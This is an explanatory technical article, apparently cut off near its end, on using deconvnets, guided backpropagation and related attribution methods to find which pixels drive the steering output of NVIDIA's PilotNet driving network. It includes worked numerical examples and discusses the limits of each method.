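# Deconvolution as a probe of trained driving networks: finding the pixels behind a steering decision

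## The steering network and what it means for a pixel to drive its output

Deconvolution methods trace activity inside a trained image-processing network back to the pixels that produced it. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus published the best-known version, the deconvnet, in 2014 for networks that classify photographs. Engineers at NVIDIA later adapted the idea to networks that steer cars. A steering network turns a camera image into a number through steps that a person can't readily interpret. A picture of the pixels that drive that number would help engineers find faults, and might show whether the car was following a lane marking or the shadow next to it. How far to trust such a picture depends partly on the network's structure and partly on what it means for a pixel to drive the output.

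### Learning to steer by imitation

Many steering networks learn by behaviour cloning, which is supervised training of a controller to reproduce an expert's recorded commands. In driving, the expert is a human driver. A car records video together with the driver's steering, and the network learns to predict from each frame the steering recorded at that moment. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) called behaviour cloning the dominant approach in end-to-end driving, where a single network replaces the usual separate modules for perception, planning and control.

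In 1989 Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University built ALVINN, a small network that steered a vehicle on public roads. In the early 2000s the US defence research agency DARPA funded DAVE, a project whose radio-controlled car drove through cluttered terrain and crashed about every 20 metres. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) reports that figure and describes the much larger successor that NVIDIA soon named PilotNet.

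All of these systems learned from very little supervision. PilotNet's training data gave one steering value per image, with no labels for lanes, kerbs or other cars. The network had to learn useful cues by itself, so its builders could not know in advance which ones it would find.

### The parts of a convolutional network

PilotNet is a convolutional network, and the backward methods retrace its operations. A colour image enters the network as a stack of grids of numbers, one per colour channel. A convolution slides a small block of weights, called a filter or kernel, across that stack. At each position it multiplies every weight by the value beneath it and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid, called a feature map. Because the weights are the same at every position, the feature map shows where in the image the filter's pattern occurs. A layer usually has dozens of filters, so it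 produces dozens of maps, which become the next layer's input.

After the convolution, the network applies the ReLU, a function that keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. Each value in the resulting feature map is called an activation. An activation of zero contributes nothing to the next layer.

Two devices shrink the maps. Stride is the distance the filter moves between one position and the next: with stride 2 it skips every other position. Max pooling instead divides a map into patches and keeps only the largest value in each. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, give the size of the output along one axis, for input size i, kernel size k, stride s and no padding at the borders:

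o = ⌊(i − k) / s⌋ + 1

The brackets mean rounding down. When the division leaves a remainder, the filter does not cover some rows or columns at the far edge.

The network ends with the head, a few fully connected layers that turn the last feature maps into the final output. Each unit in the head takes every value of the previous layer as input, so its position in the layer does not correspond to a location in the image.

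### PilotNet, layer by layer

*Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) describes PilotNet as a normalisation layer with fixed settings, five convolutional layers and three fully connected layers. The input is an image 66 pixels high and 200 wide, split into one brightness and two colour channels. The network uses strides rather than pooling to shrink its feature maps. The receptive fields in the last column (the region of the input that can affect one unit) are calculated from the published kernel sizes and strides.

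| Layer | Kernel and stride | Output: maps, height × width | Receptive field, pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised input | none | 3 maps, 66×200 | 1×1 |
| Convolution 1 | 5×5, stride 2 | 24 maps, 31×98 | 5×5 |
| Convolution 2 | 5×5, stride 2 | 36 maps, 14×47 | 13×13 |
| Convolution 3 | 5×5, stride 2 | 48 maps, 5×22 | 29×29 |
| Convolution 4 | 3×3, stride 1 | 64 maps, 3×20 | 45×45 |
| Convolution 5 | 3×3, stride 1 | 64 maps, 1×18 | 61×61 |
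| Fully connected | none | 100, then 50, then 10 units | all columns of the last maps |
| Output | none | one number, 1/r | as above |

The formula above reproduces every map size. For the first layer, (66 − 5) / 2 is 30.5, which rounds down to 30, and adding 1 gives 31 rows. The published diagram has "1164 neurons" where the last maps become a single list, but 64 × 1 × 18 is 1,152. The label is probably a mistake, because an extra layer of 1,164 units would push the network past a million parameters. The sizes in the table give a total of 252,219 parameters, close to the 250 thousand that the 2016 paper reports.

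By the same count, the head contains 120,871 of those parameters, nearly half. The designers intended the convolutional layers to extract features and the head to act as the controller. But they pointed out that these roles aren't strictly separate in a network trained end to end, so some of the selection of relevant features may happen after the last feature map.

The receptive field grows by a simple rule. Each layer adds (k − 1) times the product of all the strides before it:

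- 5
- 5 + 4 × 2 = 13
- 13 + 4 × 4 = 29
- 29 + 2 × 8 = 45
- 45 + 2 × 8 = 61

A unit in the last map therefore depends on a square of 61 by 61 pixels, which covers 61 of the image's 66 rows. Because the map is also only one row high, the position of an activation gives information about left and right but not about height. A strong activation in the seventh column, for example, means that something in a band 61 pixels wide excited the filter, anywhere from the top of the image almost to the bottom. The network may still encode height through which of the 64 filters respond, and the head can use that.

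This matters for driving because, on a flat road, a marking low in the image is close to the car and one near the horizon is far away. The last map cannot separate them by position, so any vertical detail in a finished picture has to come from the earlier layers. Horizontal precision is also limited, because the fields of neighbouring units start 8 pixels apart and overlap by 53.

The rounding also means that if the filters start at the top left corner, as they normally do, the bottom five rows and the rightmost three columns of the image never reach the last map. Changing those pixels could not alter the steering unless the normalisation layer uses statistics from the whole image.

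Like PilotNet, the two related steering networks that Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016) trained in *VisualBackProp* end in maps one row high. Each network has ten convolutional layers, and the final maps are 17 columns wide in one and 8 in the other.

### Training, and a network that steered by the wrong pixels

PilotNet outputs the inverse of the turning radius r, which is measured in metres. A car driving straight has an infinite turning radius, which no network could output, whereas 1/r passes smoothly through zero from left turns (negative) to right turns (positive). Using 1/r also makes the command independent of a particular car's geometry. Training minimised the mean squared error between the network's 1/r and the target.

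By late March 2016 NVIDIA had collected about 72 hours of driving. The team kept only frames in which the driver stayed in a lane, sampled them at ten per second, and included extra frames of curves so that the network would not learn to just go straight.

However, a competent driver rarely drifts towards the edge of the lane, so recordings of good driving give the network few examples of how to recover. Once the network makes a small error, it receives images unlike any in its training set, which Tampuu and colleagues call the distribution shift problem. NVIDIA created the missing examples by adding cameras to the left and right of the central one and warping their images to simulate other shifts and rotations. It labelled each altered image with the steering that would return the car to the desired position and heading within two seconds.

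The warping treated everything below the horizon as flat ground, which distorted poles, trees and other cars. In 2016 Bojarski and colleagues judged that these distortions were not a big problem for training. On a typical drive in New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns.

The distortions did matter later. Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*, reported that in mid-2019 new versions kept improving in NVIDIA's simulator while their driving on real roads became less stable. The simulator used the same warping on recorded video, and the networks had learned to steer by the distortions, which showed how far the software had moved the viewpoint from the recorded path and therefore which way to steer to get back to it.

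To measure the effect, the team recorded the same highway twice, once with the driver close to the left edge of the lane and once close to the right, and ran the network in simulation on each recording. A network that used the road would keep to the centre both times, while one that used the distortions would lean towards the human driver's side. On a scale where 0% means no lean and 100% means driving exactly like the human, networks often scored above 50%. When the team trained on lane centres marked by people instead of the drivers' own paths, the score fell below 5%. The effect also appeared on synthetic flat scenes, where the cues were too subtle for people to see, so a person looking at an image may be unable to tell what the network used.

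By 2020, PilotNet had switched to a residual network, in which shortcuts carry values around some layers. It produced a planned path, because a steering angle alone does not determine where a real car will go. Its last map had four rows and ten columns.

Current end-to-end planners have moved further from the 2016 design. *Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines three of them, UniAD, GenAD and BridgeAD, which take in images from six cameras and plan a trajectory over several time steps. Such planners combine several components and use attention, the core operation of transformer networks. Yang and colleagues caution that attention inside these planners may not correspond to the parts of the image that the plan depends on.

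### What "these pixels drive the steering" can mean

Saying that pixels drive the network's output can mean at least three things: that they excited a feature inside the network, that a small change in them would change the output, or that replacing them with something else does change the output. All three are often true of the same pixels, but they need not be, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

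An invented example with three pixels, a, b and c, shows how they come apart. Suppose the output is

f = 0 × ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) − ReLU(b − 1) + 10 × ReLU(c − 1)

and the image has a = 2, b = 2 and c = 1.01. The output is then 1.1.

| Pixel | Activations it excites | Derivative of the output | Drop in output with the pixel at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 2 and 1 | 0 | 1 |
| c | 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 |

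Pixel a excites a strong feature that the head gives no weight. Pixel b accounts for most of the output, but its derivative is zero because a small change in b moves two features whose effects cancel. Pixel c is the only one with a positive derivative, and it contributes very little. A method that ranks pixels by activation would highlight a, while one that ranks them by derivative would highlight only c.

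Deconvolution starts from the first claim, excitation. The deconvnet works back from an activation, and VisualBackProp, NVIDIA's method, combines averaged feature maps from all the convolutional layers. Neither needs the fully connected layers. *VisualBackProp* gives a mathematical argument that its values approximate each pixel's contribution to the activations of the last convolutional layer, rather than to the steering output. *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset* (2021), which used the method on its own driving network, concludes that because the method ignores the fully connected layers, it is hard to maintain that it finds the region that contributes to the output. Those layers hold nearly half of PilotNet's parameters.

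Evidence for the second claim, sensitivity, comes from the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) calls this local attribution and contrasts it with global attribution, the effect of a feature measured against a baseline. The derivative does involve the head, but it describes only tiny changes around the present image, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if a lane marking disappeared. Bojarski and colleagues avoided gradients because a neuron can have a large gradient and still make a small contribution, as pixel c does.

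*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) argues that a single map of the image cannot capture both local and global attribution. A linear model with D inputs has D + 1 parameters, one weight for each input and a constant, but the map has only D numbers, so it must leave something out. The paper extends this argument to piecewise linear networks, such as those built from convolutions and ReLUs. It classes the deconvnet as a local method, like the plain gradient. The result concerns formal definitions and does not show that local and global maps disagree badly on any given road scene, but it does mean that a good score on one kind of attribution cannot replace a test of the other. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) likewise recommends comparing local and global explanations separately.

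Testing the third claim, replacement, requires changing the image, running the network again and measuring how the output changes. This gives the most direct evidence about the steering command, but the result depends on the values substituted. In the example above, setting b to 0 lowers the output by 1, while setting it to 1.5 changes nothing.

It also matters whether the test removes a region or keeps it, and Yang and colleagues score both. A region is sufficient if the planner produces nearly the same trajectory when a neutral value fills the rest of the image. It is necessary if removing it changes the trajectory substantially. On a road with two clear lane lines, either of which is enough to steer by, each line is sufficient but neither is necessary. An engineer who erased only the left line would see no change and might wrongly conclude that the network does not use it.

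NVIDIA's own descriptions of PilotNet move between these claims. Its blog post *Explaining How End-to-End Deep Learning Steers a Self-Driving Car* describes the highlighted pixels as those "most influential for PilotNet's decisions", although the highlighting comes from averaged activations, which are evidence of excitation. The 2017 paper by Bojarski and colleagues makes the stronger claim that the highlighted objects "control the steering". This claim is about what happens when the image changes, and the team tested it by shifting the highlighted pixels sideways and recording how the steering output changed.

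## How a deconvnet maps a feature activation back to pixels

A deconvnet traces one activation back to the pixels by applying the trained network's operations in reverse order, with no further training. The name comes from earlier work on a different problem and still causes confusion about what the backward steps recover.

### From learning features to probing a trained network

In 2010 Zeiler, Krishnan and colleagues, in *Deconvolutional Networks*, described a way of learning image features without labels. A convolutional network computes its features directly from the pixels. Their model works the other way round and treats the image as a sum of feature maps, each convolved with a filter:

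y = z₁ ∗ f₁ + z₂ ∗ f₂ + … + z_K ∗ f_K

Here y is one colour channel of the image, the z's are feature maps, the f's are filters and ∗ stands for convolution. Given the image and the filters, a computer has to search for the feature maps. Many sets of maps would reproduce the image, so the search also penalises active features, which favours solutions with few of them. The group adapted algorithms from image deblurring for this search. The name deconvolution was accurate for this model, because engineers use the word for recovering an unknown signal from its convolution with a known filter.

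A year later, *Adaptive Deconvolutional Networks for Mid and High Level Feature Learning* (Zeiler, Taylor and Fergus, 2011) added max pooling between the layers. Max pooling discards the position of each maximum, which a model needs to rebuild the image, so the 2011 model stored these positions in variables called switches. After training on 3,060 photographs, the model could rebuild an image from any of its four layers by alternately returning values to their stored positions and convolving them with the filters.

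Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013; conference version 2014), kept this downward path and attached it to an ordinary image classifier. They used the deconvnet "just as a probe of an already trained convnet". It takes its feature maps from the classifier's forward pass instead of searching for them. Its backward pass reuses the classifier's filters, which were trained to distinguish categories, not to reconstruct images.

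### The backward pass

The classifiers that Zeiler and Fergus studied repeat one block several times: a convolution, a ReLU and, in some layers, max pooling and a contrast normalisation that rescales the responses across feature maps. To examine one activation, they proceeded as follows:

1. Run an image through the network and record the position of the maximum in every pooling region.
2. Choose one activation in some layer and set all the others in that layer to zero.
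3. Unpool: put each value back at the recorded position of the maximum it came from, with zeros everywhere else. (A layer without pooling skips this step.)
4. Rectify: apply the ReLU.
5. Filter: apply the transposed version of the layer's filters, which gives an estimate of the activity in the layer beneath.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 layer by layer until the result has the size of the image.

None of these steps reverses the contrast normalisation or subtracts the constant that each filter adds to its responses, so the values in the finished picture are not on the original photograph's brightness scale. Zeiler and Fergus also enhanced the colour contrast in some of their printed pictures.

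### Transposed convolution

An invented image with one row of seven pixels can illustrate the arithmetic. The filter is (−1, 1), so each response is the right pixel minus the left one. A positive response means the brightness rises from left to right there.

| Stage of the forward pass | Values |
|---|---|
| Input | 0, 1, 3, 0, 0, 2, 2 |
| Filter responses | 1, 2, −3, 0, 2, 0 |
| After the ReLU | 1, 2, 0, 0, 2, 0 |
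| After max pooling in pairs | 2, 0, 2 |

Sliding the filter along the image is the same as multiplying the column of seven pixels by this matrix:

```
      −1   1   0   0   0   0   0
       0  −1   1   0   0   0   0
W  =   0   0  −1   1   0   0   0
       0   0   0  −1   1   0   0
       0   0   0   0  −1   1   0
       0   0   0   0   0  −1   1
```

Each row of W holds the filter at one position. The entry in row i and column j is the weight of pixel j in response i.

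The filtering step of the deconvnet is a transposed convolution. It multiplies by Wᵀ, the transpose of W, which has the same entries with rows and columns exchanged. This turns six feature-map values into seven pixels. Each value multiplies a copy of the filter, which is placed over the pixels the filter had read, and overlapping copies add up. If the forward layer had a stride of 2, neighbouring copies start two pixels apart. If the layer had many filters, the copies from all its feature maps add up in the same picture.

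A program can carry out the same step by sliding a flipped filter. In the example, it would add a zero at each end of the six-value map and slide (1, −1) along it. For images, it flips the filter both vertically and horizontally. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2021) derive this for a 3×3 input and a 2×2 filter in *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification*. They write out the four responses and collect, for each input value, the weights that connect it to them. A corner value enters one response and the centre value enters all four, and the collected weights form the original filter rotated by 180 degrees.

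Mathematicians call the operation convolution only when the filter is rotated, and correlation when it is not, as Zeiler (2014) explains in an appendix to *Hierarchical Convolutional Deep Learning in Computer Vision*. By that usage, the forward step of most networks is a correlation, and the backward step that people call deconvolution is a convolution.

By either name, the backward step does not undo the forward one. Multiplying all six responses by Wᵀ, including the negative one, gives (−1, −1, 5, −3, −2, 2, 0), which is not the input. A true deconvolution would look for an image that produces the responses (1, 2, −3, 0, 2, 0). That is easy in this case. Call the unknown first pixel c and add the responses one after another, and the image must be

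(c, c + 1, c + 3, c, c, c + 2, c + 2)

When c = 0, this is exactly the original. No method can recover c from the responses, because the filter measures only differences between neighbours. The transpose would return the original image only if WᵀW were the identity matrix, and ordinary training does not favour such filters.

*Multiscale Adaptive Representation of Signals* (2015) replaced the flipped filters of a deconvnet with reconstruction filters computed by solving an equation. Images rebuilt with the flipped filters lost more information the higher the layer they started from, while those rebuilt with the computed filters lost none.

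This loss matters less for a probe than it would for image compression. A perfect inverse applied to a whole layer would return the whole photograph, so an engineer couldn't see what the network had picked out of it. The transpose is useful because it sends an activation back to the pixels that fed it, in proportion to their weights. The procedure doesn't uncover an original signal hidden in the feature map, though the name "deconvolution" suggests that it does.

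### Unpooling with switches

Suppose an engineer wants to know what produced the first of the three pooled values in the example. The engineer sets the other two to zero, which leaves (2, 0, 0), and then unpools. The result depends on where unpooling places the 2.

| Where the value 2 goes | Unpooled map | Picture after transposed filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Position recorded by the switch | 0, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, −2, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
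| Always the first position of the pair | 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | −2, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Half to each position | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | −1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

With the switch, the picture shows a dark second pixel and a bright third pixel, where the input rises from 1 to 3. Without the switch, a program needs a fixed rule for placing the value. If it always uses the first position, the edge lands one pixel too far left, on the smaller rise from 0 to 1. If it splits the value between the two positions, the edge spreads over three pixels. A fixed rule can also be right by luck, as the first-position rule is for the third pooled value, which came from the first position of its pair.

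Even the correct picture reproduces only the position and direction of the edge, not its height. The input rises by 2 between those pixels, while the picture rises by 4, from −2 to 2, because the transpose does not correct for the size of the filter's weights.

Unpooling is itself a transpose. Zeiler, Taylor and Fergus showed in 2011 that once the switches are fixed, max pooling amounts to multiplying by a matrix P of zeros and ones that selects the maxima, and unpooling multiplies by Pᵀ. For a pooled activation a in the second layer, with all other values zero, the whole backward pass is therefore

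picture = W₁ᵀ ReLU( P₁ᵀ W₂ᵀ ReLU( P₂ᵀ a ) )

The formula also covers overlapping pooling regions, such as those in the 2013 classifier, which pools over 3×3 regions with a stride of 2. One activation can then be the maximum of several regions, and the transpose sums the values returned to it.

The ReLUs in this formula had no effect in the example because the chosen value was positive. They matter when a higher layer has negative weights. Suppose a second-layer filter (1, −1) is applied to the first two pooled values, 2 and 0, giving a response of 2. This filter responds to a rise in the first pair of positions unless there is an equally strong rise in the second pair. The transposed filter produces (2, −2, 0). After unpooling, rectification removes the −2, and the final picture is again (0, −2, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0). The picture doesn't show that a rise in the second pair would have weakened the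 response.

Zeiler and Fergus justified rectification by arguing that real feature maps contain no negative values, so reconstructed ones shouldn't either. Ayyar and colleagues point out that rectification is the only step where the deconvnet differs from an ordinary gradient calculation. Its drawback is that the deconvnet tends to show what excited a unit and leave out what would have suppressed it.

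Because of rectification, the deconvnet's pictures of two activations need not add up to the picture of both together, since one activation can send back a negative value that cancels a positive value from the other. In the 2011 model they did add up, because that model was linear once the switches were fixed. The difference matters when comparing published pictures, because Zeiler and Fergus projected single activations, whereas *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2018) keeps the entire feature map of one filter and projects all its activations at once.

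### How much of the picture comes from the switches

Much of what a viewer recognises in a reconstruction comes from the recorded positions. In 2011 Zeiler and colleagues tested this by rebuilding images from the 25 strongest activations in a layer with different kinds of unpooling. With the recorded positions, reconstructions from the third layer were sharp. Spreading each value evenly over its pooling region blurred them, and placing it at the centre of the region made the edges jitter. Their model also pooled across neighbouring feature maps, and when the unpooling ignored which map had held the maximum, the objects were badly deformed. A classifier using the rebuilt features also became less accurate.

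In *Stochastic Pooling for Regularization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a paper on reducing overfitting, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) also compared pooling methods using a deconvnet. They trained small networks with three convolutional layers and different kinds of pooling, then projected the third-layer activations for a picture of a horse back to pixels. The reconstruction contained many of the image's edges with max pooling but had no discernible structure with average pooling, which replaces each region by its mean.

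That result fits the arithmetic above. An average doesn't record which position mattered, so the backward pass can only spread each value over its region, and the spread grows with every layer. However, Zeiler and Fergus trained the networks separately, so the filters differed as well as the pooling, and their paper shows the comparison for only one image. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the loss comes from the unpooling alone.

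Another test in the same paper gives better evidence about the positions themselves. The paper proposed stochastic pooling, which picks one activation from each region at random, with probability proportional to its size. If a region's only nonzero activations are 1.6 and 2.4, their probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6. Reconstructions that used the positions picked this way looked like the max-pooling reconstruction with small local distortions. When Zeiler and Fergus instead gave every position in a region the same probability, almost all the structure disappeared, especially when they did so in the lower layers.

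*A Deep Convolutional Auto-Encoder with Pooling* (2017) found a related effect in autoencoders, which are networks that compress an image into a short code and then rebuild the image from it. The paper compared versions with and without switches on handwritten digits. The version without switches placed every value in the corner of its pooling region. It rebuilt the digits imperfectly, but its codes were the best of all the models tested for sorting the digits into groups, while those of the version with switches were the worst. The paper attributes this to the switches holding so much information about location that the code needs to hold less. Together, the code and the switches held many more numbers than the image.

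A sharp outline in a deconvnet picture is weak evidence that the chosen feature represents the outlined object, because much of the sharpness comes from positions that the forward pass recorded from that image.

### What Zeiler and Fergus found in an image classifier

The network in Zeiler and Fergus's 2013 visualisation paper had five convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones. They trained it on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 categories. Its design was close to that of AlexNet, with which Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues had won the 2012 ImageNet competition by a wide margin.

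To see what a feature map responded to, they took its nine highest activations across the validation images, which the network had not seen in training. They projected each activation back to pixels separately and printed the results beside the matching image patches. Showing nine projections instead of one gives an idea of how much the pattern can vary. For layers 2 to 5 they printed a random subset of the feature maps, which makes it less likely that the published pictures are only the most appealing ones.

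The pictures grew more complex from layer to layer:

- **Layer 2:** corners, and edges combined with colours
- **Layer 3:** textures, such as mesh patterns and text
- **Layer 4:** parts typical of certain categories, such as dogs' faces and birds' legs
- **Layer 5:** whole objects in varying poses, such as keyboards and dogs

Qin and colleagues repeated the exercise on CaffeNet and found much the same progression. This confirms that the result is repeatable, but CaffeNet is a replication of AlexNet and was also trained on ImageNet, so the finding provides little evidence about other designs or tasks.

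The reconstructions can be more informative than the photographs. The nine patches for one feature map in layer 5 seemed to have little in common, but the reconstructions showed that the map was responding to the grass in the background, not the objects in front of it. This finding concerns only one of the 256 maps in that layer, and it doesn't show whether the classifier relied on grass to name any of the objects.

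The pictures also show each feature map only at its extremes, because they come from its nine strongest activations across a validation set of 50,000 images. A map whose top nine images all contain grass may respond more weakly to other things in ordinary images, and the top nine would not reveal them. An engineer investigating a steering decision is usually interested in a particular frame, where most maps will be far from their maximum.

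Zeiler and Fergus also projected the strongest activation of selected feature maps back to pixels throughout training. The resulting pictures for the lower layers settled within a few passes through the training data, while those for the upper layers took 40 to 50 passes. Some pictures changed abruptly because a different image now produced the strongest activation.

The most practical result was a change to AlexNet's design. AlexNet's first layer used 11×11-pixel filters with a stride of 4. These filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns but little in between, and the second-layer reconstructions contained aliasing artefacts. Aliasing occurs when a network samples an image too coarsely to capture its detail, so fine patterns show up as false coarser ones. For example, a filter that moves four pixels at a time gives the same output at every step across stripes that repeat every four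 pixels, as it would across a uniform surface.

Zeiler and Fergus reduced the first-layer filters to 7×7 pixels and the stride to 2. The artefacts disappeared from the second-layer pictures, and the classifier improved. Its top five predictions missed the correct category for 16.5% of the validation images, compared with 18.1% for their copy of AlexNet.

This is good evidence that deconvnet pictures can help an engineer find a fault, but weaker evidence that the diagnosis was exactly right. The redesign changed the filter size and the stride together, and the tested version also used a stride of 2 in the second layer. Any of these changes could have improved accuracy by preserving more detail, even if the visible artefacts were harmless.

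### What a reconstruction shows

A reconstruction shows one activation in one image, and it depends on the image mainly through the switches. In 2011 Zeiler, Taylor and Fergus started from the same fourth-layer feature map for several photographs and got quite different pictures, because the switch settings differed from photograph to photograph. The 2013 paper stresses that its reconstructions are not samples from the model, meaning that the network did not generate them as typical examples of what a feature represents.

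Activation maximisation tries to produce an image that makes a chosen unit respond as strongly as possible. It usually starts with random pixels and changes them step by step, so the result doesn't depend on any particular photograph. A deconvnet reconstruction can't replace this image because it contains only structure that was present in the input photograph and passed through the recorded switches.

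A reconstruction also does not depict the network's output. In the 2013 classifier, the last convolutional layer passes 9,216 values to the fully connected layers, and each reconstruction from the top of the convolutional part starts from one of them. The later layers may give that value no weight, as happened to pixel a in the three-pixel example.

Descriptions of the deconvnet often blur the difference between the pixels behind a feature activation and the pixels behind the network's output. Ayyar and colleagues introduce it as a mapping from the output score to the pixels, although the steps they list start from the feature maps of a chosen layer. Zeiler and Fergus wrote that the reconstructions implicitly show which parts of an image are discriminative, because the network was trained to discriminate between categories. This is reasonable for features in general, since training tends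 to keep useful ones, but a particular activation may matter little to the output for a particular image. In their own occlusion test, which covered parts of a photograph with a grey square, the strongest top-layer feature in a picture of a car responded to the lettering on its side, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel.

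## What changes when the network steers: no pooling, one signed output

The classifiers that Zeiler and Fergus examined had max pooling and a separate output for each category. PilotNet shrinks its feature maps with strides instead of pooling, so there are no switches to record, and its single output is positive for right turns and negative for left turns. An engineer who applies an unmodified deconvnet to PilotNet will get pictures that reveal little about the frame or show evidence for only one turning direction.

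### A backward pass without switches

Steering networks have good reason to avoid max pooling, because it discards the exact position of a feature, and position matters more for steering than for naming an object. Kim and Canny (2017) left it out of their steering network for this reason in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*. But max pooling also provides the switches, the record of where each maximum occurred, which a deconvnet uses as its main link between the reconstruction and the input image. A network without pooling has no switches.

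A strided convolution is still a matrix multiplication, so the backward pass can go through it using the transposed matrix. For a single activation a in PilotNet's last feature maps, the picture is

picture = W₁ᵀ ReLU( W₂ᵀ ReLU( W₃ᵀ ReLU( W₄ᵀ ReLU( W₅ᵀ a ) ) ) )

The camera image affects this result only through the size of a. Doubling a doubles every value in the picture, so any two frames that activate the same unit give the same picture apart from its contrast. Each filter produces the same pattern in every column, shifted by 8 pixels per column. PilotNet's last layer has 1,152 units but only 64 filters, so single activations can produce only 64 different patterns. An engineer can use these patterns to study the filters, but can learn from them only which unit was active in a given frame.

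The one-row image used earlier to explain unpooling shows what goes wrong. Suppose the second layer replaces max pooling with a filter (1, 1) with a stride of 2, which adds the two values in each pair.

| Stage | First image | Second image |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0, 1, 3, 0, 0, 2, 2 | 0, 3, 3, 0, 0, 2, 2 |
| First layer after the ReLU | 1, 2, 0, 0, 2, 0 | 3, 0, 0, 0, 2, 0 |
| Second layer | 3, 0, 2 | 3, 0, 2 |
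| Deconvnet picture of the first value | −3, 0, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0 | −3, 0, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The picture spreads the edge over three pixels. That is right for the first image, where the brightness rises in two steps, but wrong for the second, where the whole rise is between the first two pixels. The second layer's values are the same for both images, so the deconvnet produces the same picture for both.

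Projecting a whole feature map at once, as Qin and colleagues did, would make PilotNet's pictures vary more from frame to frame. The frame would still affect them only by determining which units were active and how strongly.

### Guided backpropagation

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, ran into the same problem with an image classifier. They wanted to know whether classifiers needed pooling, so they replaced it with convolutions of stride 2. Their ImageNet version had 12 convolutional layers. Its top prediction was wrong for 41.2% of the validation images, compared with 40.7% for AlexNet, so removing pooling reduced accuracy only slightly.

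Without switches, the deconvnet gave usable patterns for the first three layers but no sharp, recognisable structure for the higher ones. Springenberg and colleagues explained that higher layers are more invariant. No single pattern can represent what excites a unit there because it responds to many different-looking inputs. The backward pass therefore needs information from the particular image to produce a reasonable picture.

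They took that information from the ReLUs. During the forward pass, each ReLU either passes its input on or blocks it, and which ones do so depends on the image. An ordinary gradient calculation already uses this record. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, had shown that it differs from the deconvnet only at the ReLU. The gradient keeps the signal where the forward input was positive, while the deconvnet keeps it where the signal itself is positive. Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg and colleagues proposed, applies both conditions. An invented example with four ReLU units shows the result of each rule:

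| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward input | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Backward signal | 1 | 2 | −1 | −3 |
| Gradient | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Deconvnet | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unit 2 was off in the forward pass, so a small change in its input would have had no effect, but the deconvnet sends its largest signal through it. Unit 3 was on, and raising its input would have lowered the activation under study. The gradient records this as a negative value, and the other two methods discard it.

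In the one-row example, guided backpropagation locates both edges correctly. For the first image, it gives the same picture as the deconvnet. For the second image, the first layer's second response is zero, so the method blocks the signal there and gives (−3, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). The plain gradient would locate the edges equally well here, because no negative signals arise.

To compare the methods on real photographs, Springenberg and colleagues replaced the strides in their trained network with 2×2 max pooling, which gave the deconvnet switches to use. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without switches, while the deconvnet failed completely without them. They acknowledged that adding pooling after training might have disadvantaged the deconvnet, so they also tried CaffeNet, which was trained with pooling. Guided backpropagation again gave the cleaner pictures.

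However, they judged the pictures by eye, and a clean picture may not accurately show what the network relies on. *How Do ConvNets Understand Image Intensity?* (2023) notes that guided backpropagation tends to emphasise edges whether or not they matter to the output. This is a particular concern in driving because lane markings and kerbs are edges, so a picture that highlights them looks right even if the network makes little use of them.

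The choice of rule is less clear in copies of PilotNet that use the ELU instead of the ReLU. In its usual form, the ELU leaves a positive input unchanged and turns a negative input x into eˣ − 1. The forward inputs in the table become 2, −0.63, 3 and −0.86. For negative inputs the slope is eˣ, which is less than 1 but never zero, so the gradient becomes (1, 0.74, −1, −0.41).

With the ELU, feature maps contain negative values, so Zeiler and Fergus's argument for rectifying the backward signal no longer holds. Guided backpropagation also loses part of its justification, because unit 2 now passes on about 37% of any small change in its input. A program could keep the original conditions and return (1, 0, 0, 0), or it could multiply by the ELU's slope and then remove negative values, which gives (1, 0.74, 0, 0). Anyone publishing such a map for an ELU network should say which version they used.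 The comparison by Springenberg and colleagues doesn't show which is better, because the networks they visualised used ReLUs.

### One number for left and right

An engineer can find the evidence for "dog" in an image classifier by starting from the dog output. A steering network outputs a single number for both left and right, so evidence for one direction can cancel evidence for the other.

Suppose a feature p responds to the left lane line and pushes the car to the right, while a feature q responds to the right lane line and pushes the car to the left. Let the output be

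s = p − q

On a straight road with the car in the centre of its lane, p and q might both be 4. The contributions of +4 and −4 cancel, so the car goes straight. Both lines matter, because the car would swerve if either disappeared.

A deconvnet normally starts from the value of the chosen unit. Here that value is 0, so the picture would be blank. Starting from a fixed value of +1 avoids this problem but introduces another:

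| Starting signal at the output | Signal reaching p | Signal reaching q | Visible after rectification |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | −1 | left line only |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | right line only |

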